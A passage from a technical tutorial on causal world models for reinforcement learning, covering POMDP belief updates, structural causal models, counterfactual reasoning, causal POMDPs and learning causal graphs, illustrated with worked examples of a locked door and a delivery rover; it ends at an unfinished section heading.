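# Causal world models for reinforcement learning and planning: structural causal models and causal POMDPs

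## World models, hidden states and causal models: the basic ideas

A world model is a model that an agent uses to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. A causal world model also specifies which variables in the environment influence which others. This lets the agent work out the effect of an action it has seldom tried, and what would have happened if it had acted differently in the past. The agents in the literature are mostly robots, driving systems and game-playing programs, but the same mathematics applies to a doctor choosing a treatment.

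In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 turned this idea into a program that learned a model from experience and planned with it. The term "world model" has since spread to video generators and much else, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition. The paper bases its formal account on a loop that operations researchers had studied for decades, in which an agent acts on an environment it can only partly observe.

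### States, rewards and beliefs

At each step of that loop, the environment is in some state. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number measuring how good the step was. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for a little less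 than earlier ones.

An agent stands in front of a door that is locked with probability 0.2. A push opens the door only if it is unlocked, and a key always opens it. An open door gives a reward of 1, and using the key subtracts 0.3. If the agent could see whether the door was locked, it would have an easy MDP to solve. It would push if the door was unlocked and use the key otherwise. Because the agent cannot see this, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

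Since the agent does not know the state, it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states. At the start it gives "locked" 0.2. After action a and observation o, the new belief in each state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b).

The agent updates its belief by carrying the old belief forward through the transition function, weighting each resulting state by how probable it makes the observation, and rescaling so that the total is 1. Suppose the agent pushes the door and it stays shut. A locked door always stays shut when pushed and an unlocked one never does, so the belief in "locked" rises from 0.2 to (1 × 0.2) / (1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8) = 1. Before the push, pushing was worth 0.8 on average and using the key 0.7. Now another push is worth 0, while using the key is still worth 0.7. The push was both an attempt to open the door and a test of the lock, and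 a POMDP does not distinguish between the two kinds of action.

An observation rarely tells an agent exactly which state it is in. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a corridor of four squares, where the third is a goal that the agent would recognise and the other three look alike. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1, and it stays where it is if it runs into an end wall. At first, it considers the three non-goal squares equally likely. It then moves east and does not see the goal.

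| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving east, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

The last row is the middle row with the goal's probability set to zero and the other entries divided by 0.667. A correctly computed belief contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future, so the agent can discard its history and choose actions from the belief alone.

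### Rollouts

An agent with a world model can simulate an action without taking it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" for a sequence of states, actions and rewards in the real environment and "rollout" for a sequence simulated in a model. In the door example, a rollout draws a lock state from the belief, applies the action and records the result. In a thousand rollouts of a push from the starting belief, the door opens about eight hundred times. From the belief after the failed push, it never opens. Rollouts can be run quickly and safely when real attempts would be slow or dangerous. Because the model describes the environment and not the task, the agent can also reuse it when the rewards change.

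All this depends on the model being right about the effects of actions, but a model can predict its data very well and still get those effects wrong.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, match them to three activities:

- *Seeing* (association): what does observing X tell me about Y? In symbols, P(y | x).
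- *Doing* (intervention): what will happen to Y if I set X? This is P(y | do(x)), and the driver's version is "if I brake hard, will I avoid an accident?"
- *Imagining* (counterfactual): given what did happen, what would Y have been under a different X? The driver now asks whether it was the hard braking that prevented the accident.

The door example shows how the first two can differ. Suppose that a porter who can see the lock has operated the door for years, pushing when it is unlocked and using the key when it is locked. Every push in the porter's log succeeded, so a model trained on the log will predict success for every push, and its predictions will also be right on next year's log. But an agent that cannot see the lock, and pushes because the model predicts success, will succeed with probability 0.8. Testing the model on the porter's logs would never expose this error. The lock influenced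 both the porter's choice and the result, so it is a confounder, a common cause of action and outcome.

When there is a confounder, ranking two actions by their logged outcomes can give the wrong order. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Treatment 0 is better because it would cure the youngest 40% of all patients, while treatment 1, for one choice of the example's free constant, would cure only the youngest 20%. In the records, nobody who received treatment 0 recovered, because they were all too old for either treatment to help, but 25% of those who received treatment 1 did. An agent that cannot see ages and relies on the records will choose treatment 1 and cure half as many people as it would with treatment 0.

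An agent learning from its own experience can also have this problem, even though it knows why it acted as it did, if its model leaves out something its policy used. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. An experienced agent has mostly hugged teddy bears and run from grizzlies. If it then fits a model that predicts reward from the sequence of actions but not the bear, the model values "visit forest, hug" at nearly 1. The true value of committing to that sequence is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Staying at home gives 0.6, which is more than even the best policy can get from the forest (0.5), but the agent goes to the forest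 because its model overestimates the reward there.

Logs can also mislead when the logged agent nearly always took the same action in a given state. A model can then fit the data while ignoring the action, as *AnyGoal* (2026) points out. Such a log contains little evidence about what other actions would do. For such reasons, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) reserves its strongest claims about the effects of actions for tests that reset the environment and carry out the alternatives.

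Not every agent needs a causal model. According to Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, an ordinary model that predicts the next state from the current state and action will learn the right effects if its input includes the full state, nothing hidden influences both action and outcome, and the data cover the relevant states and actions. Under those conditions, the predicted outcome is the same whether the action is observed or set by intervention. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, state much the same conditions and add that without them the model's output is only a prediction and should not be treated as the effect of an action.

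Even where the conditions hold, causal structure may help with unfamiliar actions, because each variable has its own mechanism and the agent can combine mechanisms it learned separately. Madapathi tested this in seven small synthetic environments. Planners were scored on unsafe choices, from 0 (as good as a planner with the true model) to 1 (as bad as one that assumes actions change nothing). In the 10-variable environments, the causal model scored 0.25 and the best ordinary model 0.31, a difference within the noise. On actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training, the causal model scored 0.18 against 0.28. When the causal model had to learn the variables from observations, it did worse than the ordinary models, so the benefit depended on having the right variables.

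### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) can answer all three kinds of question. Bareinboim and colleagues define it by four parts, which for the door are these:

1. *Exogenous noise*, the inputs that nothing inside the model causes. Here it is a single number U, equal to 1 if somebody locked the door last night and 0 if not.
2. *Variables* that the model does explain: the lock L, the action A and the door D.
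3. *Equations*, one for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and the noise. L = U. D = "open" if A is "key" or L is 0, and "shut" otherwise. The equation for A is the policy of whoever is acting; for the porter, A = "key" if L is 1 and "push" if L is 0.
4. *A probability distribution over the noise*: U is 1 with probability 0.2.

All the randomness is in the noise U, and once U has a value, the equations determine the other variables. The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes, in this case L → A, L → D and A → D.

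An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. To compute the effect of do(A = push), we replace the porter's rule with A = "push" and run the model over the noise distribution. The door opens whenever U is 0, which has probability 0.8. With the porter's rule left in, the same model gives the success rate from the log, where every push succeeds. Replacing the porter's rule with another policy, instead of a fixed action, is also an intervention. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) show in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that any POMDP can be written as an SCM, and they use this kind of intervention to compare policies.

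### The three steps of a counterfactual

Now the agent has pushed, without seeing the lock, and the door has stayed shut. Would the key have opened it? *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, defines the answer by a procedure of three steps, whose traditional names are abduction, action and prediction:

1. *Infer the noise.* Update the distribution of U on what happened. A push fails only if U is 1, so U is 1 with certainty.
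2. *Change the action.* Replace the equation for A with A = "key".
3. *Recompute.* Run the equations with the inferred noise. D comes out "open", so the key would certainly have worked.

With "push" in the second step, D is "shut", so another push never works in the same world. In a fresh world, where U is drawn again, a push works with probability 0.8. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) observes that the steps distinguish Pearl's levels. The procedure answers questions about seeing if it omits the change of action, and questions about doing if it omits the inference of the noise. Questions about imagining generally require both.

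| Question about the door | Level | Chance that it opens |
|---|---|---|
| The porter's log records a push. Did the door open? | Seeing | 1 |
| The agent is about to push. Will it open? | Doing | 0.8 |
| A push has failed. Would a push in the same world have worked? | Imagining | 0 |
| A push has failed. Would the key have worked? | Imagining | 1 |

The answer to a counterfactual question can be uncertain. If the agent had used the key first, the door would have opened whatever the state of the lock, so the agent would have learned nothing about U. The probability that a push would have worked instead would still be 0.8.

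The door is a special case because its lock doesn't change. "Would the key have worked?" and "will the key work now?" therefore have the same answer, and an up-to-date belief is enough to answer both. Often, though, the noise changes from one moment to the next. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat that a hidden current pushes off its heading. Where the boat would have ended up on another heading depends on the current it actually met, but a prediction for the next trip has to average over the currents it might meet.

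Predictions from current world models often answer the wrong one of these questions. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) consider a recording in which a red car comes out of a side street, and ask what the camera would have filmed had the driver accelerated. The usual method gives the model only the new path and the frames from before the red car appeared, so the model produces a plausible drive that may have no red car in it. This is the same mistake as still answering 0.8 after learning that the push failed. The method skips the first step, which is to infer from the whole recording what world the car was in.

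Answering a counterfactual question requires the right equations, and these are harder to get than accurate predictions. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) found that data from one level of the hierarchy (observations, interventions, counterfactuals) are almost never enough to answer questions at the level above. Two models can therefore predict the same results for every experiment but give different answers to a counterfactual question.

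### What the models are for

Causal world models have three main uses. The first is planning, where the agent compares actions before taking any, such as pushing a locked door or fetching the key. The second is simulating alternatives to past events, so that the agent can also learn about using the key from a failed push. Buesing and colleagues compare this to Alice, who took one of two jobs and later learned what both companies are like, so she can judge her choice on the facts instead of her earlier guesses. The third is explanation. If asked why it fetched the key instead of pushing again, the agent can answer that the door was locked and another push would have failed.

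## Writing an environment as a causal model

The door needed three variables and one source of noise, but a robot's surroundings may need dozens of variables that change at every time step, so it helps to build the model in a fixed order. We choose the variables, draw the arrows, give each variable its own transition probabilities, and separate the noise from the mechanism. Our example is a delivery rover. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) uses it to study what happens to a plan when friction or visibility changes. The numbers here are made up.

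### Variables, arrows, factors and noise

In a standard MDP the state is a single label, such as "state 137". *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) calls this an atomic representation. Causal models use a factored representation, in which a state is a list of values, one for each variable. The first step is to choose the variables and the values each can take. The rover's state has four variables: its position along a road (10 values), its battery level (5), the ground, which is firm or sandy (2), and the light, which is day or night (2). That makes 10 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 200 states. The rover has four actions: drive forward, creep forward, reverse and recharge.

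Some useful variables describe relations between objects. In Kori and Russo's example, a robot pushes blocks around a table, and the model has variables for each block's position and colour, and another for whether the red block is leaning on the blue one. Omitting a variable matters because the model cannot represent an intervention on it, and it may be a confounder.

The next step is to draw the arrows. Bareinboim and colleagues draw an arrow from X to Y whenever the equation for Y takes X as an input. In a model that runs over time, most arrows lead from a variable at time t to a variable at time t+1. An arrow can also join two variables at t+1 if one affects the other faster than the model's time step, as long as no chain of arrows leads back to its starting variable. The rover's next position depends on its present position, the ground and the action. Its next battery level depends on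 the present level and the action. Ground and light each depend only on their own previous values.

With the arrows in place, one large transition table splits into four small ones, whose entries we multiply:

T(s, a, s′) = P(position′ | position, ground, a) · P(battery′ | battery, a) · P(ground′ | ground) · P(light′ | light).

The large table has a row for every combination of 200 states and 4 actions. Each row lists the probabilities of 200 next states, and since they add up to 1, 199 of them are free. The total is 800 × 199 = 159,200 numbers. The small tables have 804:

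| Next value of | Depends on | Rows | Free numbers per row | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | position, ground, action | 80 | 9 | 720 |
| Battery | battery, action | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Ground | ground | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Light | light | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | | | | **804** |

The rover therefore needs much less data to fit its model. What it learns about driving on sand with a full battery also applies at the other four battery levels, because the position table has no column for the battery.

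The last step turns each table into an equation. Suppose that on sand, driving forward moves the rover one square with probability 0.7 and leaves it stuck with probability 0.3. Let U be a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. Then position′ = position if U is below 0.3, and position + 1 otherwise. Doing this for every variable gives a model of the form

next state = f(state, action, noise).

### Every POMDP has an equivalent structural causal model

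Buesing and colleagues show that the last step always works. They write a run of an agent in a POMDP as a set of equations:

- The initial state is itself a noise variable: S₁ = U_s1.
- Each later state is Sₜ₊₁ = f_s(Sₜ, Aₜ, U_st).
- Each observation, which here includes the reward, is likewise a deterministic function with a noise term of its own.
- Each action is Aₜ = f_π(Hₜ, U_at), where Hₜ is the history of observations and actions so far.

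The noise terms are all independent of one another. The guarantee that suitable functions exist comes from a lemma that the paper calls auto-regressive uniformization. Take any random variables X₁, …, X_N with any joint distribution. There are functions f₁, …, f_N such that the variables

X′ₙ = fₙ(Uₙ, X′₁, …, X′ₙ₋₁),

with each Uₙ drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, have exactly the same joint distribution.

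The proof takes the variables in order. If Xₙ has finitely many values, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per value, each as long as the value's probability given the earlier variables. The function fₙ returns the value whose segment contains Uₙ. A uniform number lands in a segment with probability equal to the segment's length, so X′ₙ has the right distribution given the earlier variables. Because this holds for every variable, the joint distribution is also right. The equation for the rover on sand used two segments, of lengths 0.3 and 0.7. If Xₙ is continuous, fₙ instead applies the inverse of the conditional cumulative distribution function to Uₙ.

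The agent's policy is one of these equations, so switching to a different policy μ means replacing f_π with f_μ. This is the same kind of intervention as replacing the porter's rule. Because the model represents the noise explicitly, we can also infer the noise from a recorded trip and rerun that trip under the new policy. The paper's training method, counterfactually-guided policy search, is based on this.

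### Causal POMDPs

Buesing and colleagues' equations treat the whole state as one variable, so they leave out most of the structure in the rover example. Ceriscioli and Mohan put it into the definition. Their causal POMDP has seven parts, (**V**, A, T, R, **V**ₒ, O, γ):

1. **V** = (V₁, …, Vₙ), the state variables, in a fixed order.
2. A, a finite set of actions.
3. T, the transition function, which is a product with one factor per variable: T(v, a, v′) = ∏ᵢ Tᵢ(v′ᵢ | a, pa(v′ᵢ)). Here pa(v′ᵢ) stands for the values of the direct causes, or parents, of Vᵢ at the new time step.
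4. R, the reward, a function of the action and some of the state variables.
5. **V**ₒ, the variables that the agent observes.
6. O, the probability of each observation, given the new state and the action.
7. γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The parents of a variable at time t+1 can be any variables at time t and any variables at t+1 that come before it in the order. The order prevents loops within a time step.

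Ceriscioli and Mohan then assume that every observed variable is also a state variable. The model can still include faulty sensors if their readings are part of the state. Suppose the rover estimates its position with a camera that is usually right by day and often wrong at night. An ordinary POMDP would put these errors in the observation function O. Under the assumption, the camera reading instead becomes a fifth state variable, with arrows coming in from the new position and the new light, and none going out. The agent sees the reading exactly, so O gives an observation probability 1 if it matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. We can rewrite any causal POMDP in this way, so the assumption involves no loss of generality.

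Including the sensor reading in the state increases the number of states. If the reading is one of the ten positions or "nothing", the rover has 2,200 states, and a flat transition table would have over 19 million free numbers. The factored model needs only one more table, with 20 rows of 10 free numbers, which brings the total to 1,004. It also treats the sensor as a mechanism like any other, so a dirty lens is an intervention that changes the table for the reading and leaves the table for the position as it was.

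A causal POMDP is *time-homogeneous* if its transition function is the same at every time step. A diagram of two consecutive steps then describes the whole process. Nightfall does not break time-homogeneity, since light is one of the variables and the probability of its changing stays the same. Worn tyres would break it, because the same action on the same sand would have different results and nothing in the state would account for the difference. Ceriscioli and Mohan point out that if every arrow stands for a real dependence, a change in the arrows from one step to another implies a change in the transition function. The function can also change while the arrows stay the same, as when worn tyres alter the numbers in the position table. The paper represents such changes as interventions, so that an agent can plan for them.

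### Which kind of causal model to use

The 804 numbers, together with starting probabilities and a policy, make up a *causal Bayesian network*, which is a graph whose arrows stand for causal influence, with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents. We intervene on a variable by dropping its table and fixing its value. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) places this kind of model on the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. We can use it to answer questions about observations and interventions, but not counterfactuals, because it has no separate noise to carry over from what happened to what might have happened.

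In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define a *causal influence diagram* as a causal graph with decision nodes for the variables the agent chooses, utility nodes for its rewards, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides. The decision has no probabilities attached until somebody chooses a policy. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) expresses partial observability in the same way, by making a decision rule a function of the decision's parents, which need not include the whole state.

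The graph alone is enough to tell which observations could be useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, an observation is useless if the graph makes it independent of the utility once we know the decision and the other observations. Otherwise, the observation helps under some choice of equations and probabilities. Suppose the rover sees all four variables, makes one move, and gets a reward that depends only on its next position. Then knowing the ground may help, but knowing the battery level can't, whatever the equations and probabilities are. Working out the best policy does require the probabilities, and Ceriscioli and Mohan, who build causal POMDPs from influence diagrams, include them in the definition.

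A structural causal model replaces the probability tables with equations and noise. Everitt and colleagues do the same to an influence diagram and call the result a structural causal influence model, which becomes an ordinary structural causal model once the agent has a policy.

| Model | Ingredients | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Bayesian network | Arrows and a probability table for each variable | What should I expect to see? What will happen if I set X? |
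| Causal influence diagram | Arrows, decisions and utilities, often with probabilities | What is worth knowing before I decide? With probabilities, which policy is best? |
| Structural causal model | Arrows, an equation for each variable and a noise distribution | Everything a causal Bayesian network can answer, and what would have happened in this same case |

Hammond and colleagues note that each step up the hierarchy requires stricter assumptions. It therefore makes sense to use the simplest model that answers the question. An agent that only plans ahead needs to predict the effects of its actions, and a causal Bayesian network or an influence diagram with probabilities is enough for that. An agent needs a structural causal model to work out what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different.

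Schulte and Poupart show that ordinary conditional probabilities are enough if we condition on all the direct causes of the action, because observing the action and intervening to choose it then give the same answer. In their example, a hockey player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is not healthy. Player and goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2. A coach who doesn't know the player's health sees that half of the shots from close range go in. But if the coach orders a shot from there, it scores with probability 1/4, because the player may not be healthy. For the player, who knows that they are healthy, the probability is 1/2 in both cases.

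Schulte and Poupart conclude that an agent learning from its own actions usually doesn't need a special causal model, because it has access to the causes of its own choices. It must also include those causes in its model, which the agent with the teddy bear and the grizzly failed to do. It can then use conditional probabilities to answer even "what if I had shot instead of passing?", but not "I failed to score; what if I had shot instead of passing?", because the failure is evidence about the goalkeeper and everything else that was hidden at the time.

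A plain transition table doesn't show whether its probabilities come from observing actions or from intervening on them. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a shop where a hidden operating error, present on nine days in ten, reverses both the manager's ordering decision and the next day's stock level. In the records, empty shelves and no order occur together only on days without the error, and the shelves are full the next day with probability 0.1. If an agent decides not to order when the shelves are empty, the error still affects the stock on nine days in ten, so the probability of full shelves the next day is 0.82. Either number could be entered in an MDP table for the shop, whereas the structural causal model yields both and identifies 0.1 as observational and 0.82 as interventional.

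### Does the causal form add knowledge?

Rewriting an environment's model in causal form does not by itself tell an agent more about the environment. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) casts a POMDP as a structural causal model and then warns that this alone does not amount to causal reinforcement learning. This is because the uniformization lemma applies to every joint distribution, so the causal form by itself rules none of them out.

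The lemma can even turn a misleading log into a misleading causal model. The porter in the earlier example pushed unlocked doors and used the key on locked ones, so the door always opened. If we apply the lemma to the log, which records only the action and the result, we get A = "push" if U₁ is below 0.8 and "key" otherwise, and D = "open" in every case. This is a valid structural causal model that reproduces the log perfectly, but it predicts that a push will always work, when the true probability is 0.8. Buesing and colleagues avoid this problem because they start from a POMDP, whose transition function already gives the effects of actions, and they explicitly assume that there are no further hidden confounders.

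The arrows we left out of the rover model encode what we know about the rover. If we keep the order position, battery, ground, light and draw every arrow that the definition of a causal POMDP allows, the four tables have 7,200, 32,000, 40,000 and 80,000 free numbers. The total is 159,200, the same as for the flat table. Removing the arrows within a time step reduces it to 12,000, and removing the other arrows that the rover model lacks reduces it to 804. Bareinboim and colleagues point out more generally that drawing an arrow allows for an influence that may be zero, while omitting one means assuming there is no influence.

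Such an assertion can be false. The rover model has no arrow from battery to position, so in the model a rover at the lowest battery level drives as well as a fully charged one, which is wrong if the lowest level means "empty". Adding the arrow raises the total from 804 to 3,684. The missing arrow implies that the battery level doesn't help predict the next position once we know the present position, the ground and the action, so a driving log in which the rover keeps stalling at low charge would expose the mistake.

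Even a correct graph does not, on its own, determine which action is better. In Bareinboim and colleagues' example of the two treatments, changing one sign in the equation for recovery reverses which treatment is better without changing the graph.

Modeling the noise also involves assumptions, some of which make no difference to any prediction. Suppose that on sand, creeping forward fails with probability 0.1 and driving fails with probability 0.3. The rover drives and gets stuck, so we know that U was below 0.3. If creeping fails when U is below 0.1, it would have failed in a third of these cases, so the probability that creeping would have worked is 2/3. But we could also have written that creeping fails when U is above 0.9. Creeping would still fail one time in ten, so the transition table would be unchanged, but now creeping would certainly have worked. Choosing between the two equations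 means making a claim about whether the patches of sand that stop a creeping rover would also stop a driving one. Data from trips can't settle this, because the rover either drives or creeps on each trip.

Independent noise is another substantive assumption. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) argues that fully independent noise is too strict for many applications of reinforcement learning, such as healthcare, where the noise often follows the seasons. It instead requires only that past noise affects a variable through that variable's parents. For the rover, a headwind that lasts several minutes would violate independence, since a rover that has just been held back is likely to be held back again. One remedy is to add the wind to the state variables, with an arrow from its value at each step to its value at the next.

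## Finding the causal graph and fitting its equations

We drew the rover's arrows from what we know about rovers. When nobody knows enough to do that, we have to infer the arrows from data. Recorded transitions help because a variable at time t+1 can't cause one at time t. Every arrow between time steps must therefore point forward, so we only have to learn which of these arrows exist.

There are four main ways to get a graph:

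- An expert draws it. This needs no data and can include causes that no sensor records, but a mistake such as the rover's missing arrow from battery to position goes straight into the model.
- Statistical tests on recorded transitions judge each possible arrow separately. Under stated assumptions a theorem backs the result, but the transitions must cover the relevant situations.
- A neural network learns a sparse mask, which is a number between 0 and 1 for each possible arrow, while a penalty pushes the numbers towards 0. The network learns the graph and the predictions together, but a large penalty removes arrows that rarely matter and a small one keeps accidental correlations.
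- Symbolic regression searches for short formulas that reproduce the data. The variables in each formula are the parents, so people can read and check the result. The search can settle on a formula that is simple and wrong.

### Causal Dynamics Learning, step by step

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, use statistical tests. To find out whether the ground affects the rover's next position, their method predicts that position twice, once from the action and the whole current state, and once from the same information without the ground. If the second prediction is worse, there is an arrow from ground to position. The measure of "worse" is the conditional mutual information, the average over the data of

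log [ P(position′ | action, state) / P(position′ | action, state without the ground) ].

Suppose the rover always drives forward, never gets stuck on firm ground, and spends half its time on sand, where it moves with probability 0.7. A predictor that uses the ground type assigns "moves" a probability of 1 on firm ground and 0.7 on sand. Without the ground type, the predicted probability is 0.85 everywhere. The average log ratio of the first predictor's probability to the second's is 0.117. For the light, which has no effect on position, the average would be 0.

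The full method has five steps:

1. *Collect transitions*, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. *Train the predictors.* Testing every pair of variables with separate networks would take a number of networks that grows with the square of the number of variables. Wang and colleagues train one network per predicted variable. It turns each input into a list of features and keeps the largest value of each feature across the inputs. Setting an input's features to minus infinity removes that input, so the same network can predict with or without it.
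3. *Score each possible arrow* by the average log ratio on transitions held back from training.
4. *Apply a threshold.* Scores estimated from limited data are rarely exactly 0, so the method draws an arrow only if the score reaches a small number ε.
5. *Fit the equations.* The networks learn to predict each variable from its parents alone. They output probabilities for a discrete variable, and a mean and standard deviation for a continuous one.

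In practice, the steps overlap because the networks keep training while the scores converge. The result is a causal Bayesian network, which can't be used to answer counterfactual questions.

Wang and colleagues prove that one such test per pair is enough under five assumptions. First, the agent observes the full state, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. Second, every variable influences its own next value. Third, no arrows join variables within a time step. Fourth, the next values are independent of one another given the present state and action. Fifth, the data are *faithful* to the graph, meaning that every real influence produces a statistical dependence. This fails if, for instance, two influences cancel out.

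The graph also shows which variables a planner can drop. The rover's actions change its position and battery level. They don't change the ground, but the ground affects their results. The light isn't changed by the actions and doesn't affect their results, so the planner can ignore it unless a reward depends on it.

### How accurate the graphs are

Wang and colleagues compared the method with a learned mask in two main simulations. In the first, an action recolours one of ten objects, and the objects downstream of it in a hidden graph change colour in turn. In the second, a robot arm works at a tabletop with a movable block, a fixed block, a block that drifts at random, and three drifting markers that touch nothing. The table gives the percentage of possible arrows that each method correctly marked as present or absent.

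| Environment | Tests | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects, several causes of one effect | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Coloured objects, chain | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Coloured objects, fully connected | 99.1 | 97.7 |
| Robot arm | 90.2 | 84.4 |

The 90.2% score for the robot arm is less impressive than it looks, because a graph with no arrows would score roughly 75%. Of the arrows the method drew, 98% were real, but it found only 61% of the real ones. With 552 possible arrows, these figures imply that there were about 135 real ones, and that the method missed more than 50 of them and drew about two false ones.

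The graph that scored perfectly on the chain predicts well but does not show that the objects form a chain. When the first object changes colour, the second responds to the new colour within the same time step, so the first object's old colour does not help predict the second's next colour. The correct graph between time steps therefore has an arrow from the action to each object's colour, but none from one object's colour to another's.

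The main benefit appeared in unfamiliar states. Wang and colleagues moved the objects or markers to positions that never occurred in training and measured how accurately the models predicted the other variables. The causal model's accuracy hardly changed, but the accuracy of dense models, which use every variable to predict every other, fell by 60–90% in some environments. The test suits the causal model because it changes only variables that a correct model ignores when predicting the others. One dense model did about as well when the changes to the coloured objects' positions were smaller. The method had no advantage in another simulation, where the true graph was dense because any object could block any other.

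### How a learned graph goes wrong

Rare interactions are easy to miss. If only 1% of the rover's steps are on sand, the score for the arrow from ground to position falls from 0.117 to 0.014, although sand affects the rover as much as before. In the robot simulation, the method found only some of the arrows from the fixed and drifting blocks to the arm, because those blocks matter only when something bumps into them. Missing an arrow like this hardly affects average accuracy, but a dense model predicts the affected transitions better than the causal one does. Wang and colleagues reward their data-collecting policy for finding such transitions, which gave the 90.2%, against 89.1% for choosing among the robot's skills at random. A policy rewarded for any prediction error reached 88.9%. It kept moving the movable block, which is always hard to predict, and neglected the others. *WhatIf* (2026)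 generates a sparse graph for each action the robot might take, instead of using a single fixed graph.

The graph also depends on the threshold ε. With the rover's score of 0.014, the arrow stays if ε is 0.01 and disappears if it is 0.02. If the threshold is too high, the causal model predicts held-out data worse than a dense model does, and if it is too low, the predictions change when an irrelevant variable changes. Wang and colleagues chose the final thresholds for both methods by comparing the results with the true graph, which nobody has in a new environment. On a measure that covers all thresholds, the learned mask did better on the robot arm (0.893 against 0.805), so the advantage of the tests there depended partly on the choice of threshold.

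A policy that never tries some actions in some states can hide arrows. If the rover always creeps on sand and always drives on firm ground, the action and the ground can each be inferred from the other. Leaving out either one doesn't make predictions worse, so both score 0 and the method draws neither arrow. The predictions remain perfect on the log but fail as soon as the rover drives on sand. Counting how often each action appears in each state of the log can reveal the problem, and collecting more varied data can fix it. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) alternates between learning a mask and collecting data with a policy that seeks empowerment, which means influence over future states.

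Redundant variables cause the same trouble. If the state lists both a robot arm's joint angles and the position of its hand, each can substitute for the other, so both may score close to 0. The sign of this redundancy is that removing either one does no harm but removing both does. A variable can also be redundant only for a particular task. A robot that has to open door A doesn't need the variables for door B, but Causal Dynamics Learning keeps every variable the robot can control. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that also learns the reward function and keeps only the variables the task needs.

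A missing variable can create a false arrow. If a dust storm darkens the sky and then clogs the rover's wheels, and the model has no variable for dust, the light will seem to affect the position. No test on the recorded variables can remove that arrow. But the proof by Wang and colleagues implies that a variable is missing if earlier states improve a prediction made from the present state and action. Switching on a lamp would also expose the false arrow, because the rover would go no faster.

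### Using a learned graph to train a policy

*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) uses a learned causal graph. In its example, an agent pulls a lever that opens a door. Whenever the door is open, the agent receives a reward and sees a light come on. An ordinary model may treat the light as a cause of the reward.

Caron and colleagues' method collects data with a random policy and finds the causal graph with independence tests, ruling out arrows that run backwards in time. It then fits several neural networks to predict each variable from its parents, simulates rollouts from recorded states, and uses them to improve the policy. Training starts with a mix of real and simulated transitions and later uses only simulated ones. The paper calls these rollouts counterfactual, but they predict only the effects of interventions, because the method never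 infers the noise.

In a numerical version of the task, the best possible total reward was about 20. In training conditions, the causal agent earned 19.06, an agent with an ordinary model earned 18.64 and one with no model earned 18.61. When the experimenters fixed the light at 0, the causal agent still earned 19.05, while the others fell to 16.96 and 17.64. When they reversed the light's relation to the door, the agent with the ordinary model earned 1.30 and the one without a model earned 9.61. The agent with the ordinary model did worse than the one without a model because its reward predictor also relied on the light. This was a toy task with two state variables, and both changes affected only the variable that the causal agent had learned to ignore. The causal agent's model would also have been wrong if the lever had started to work differently.

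### Equations that people can read

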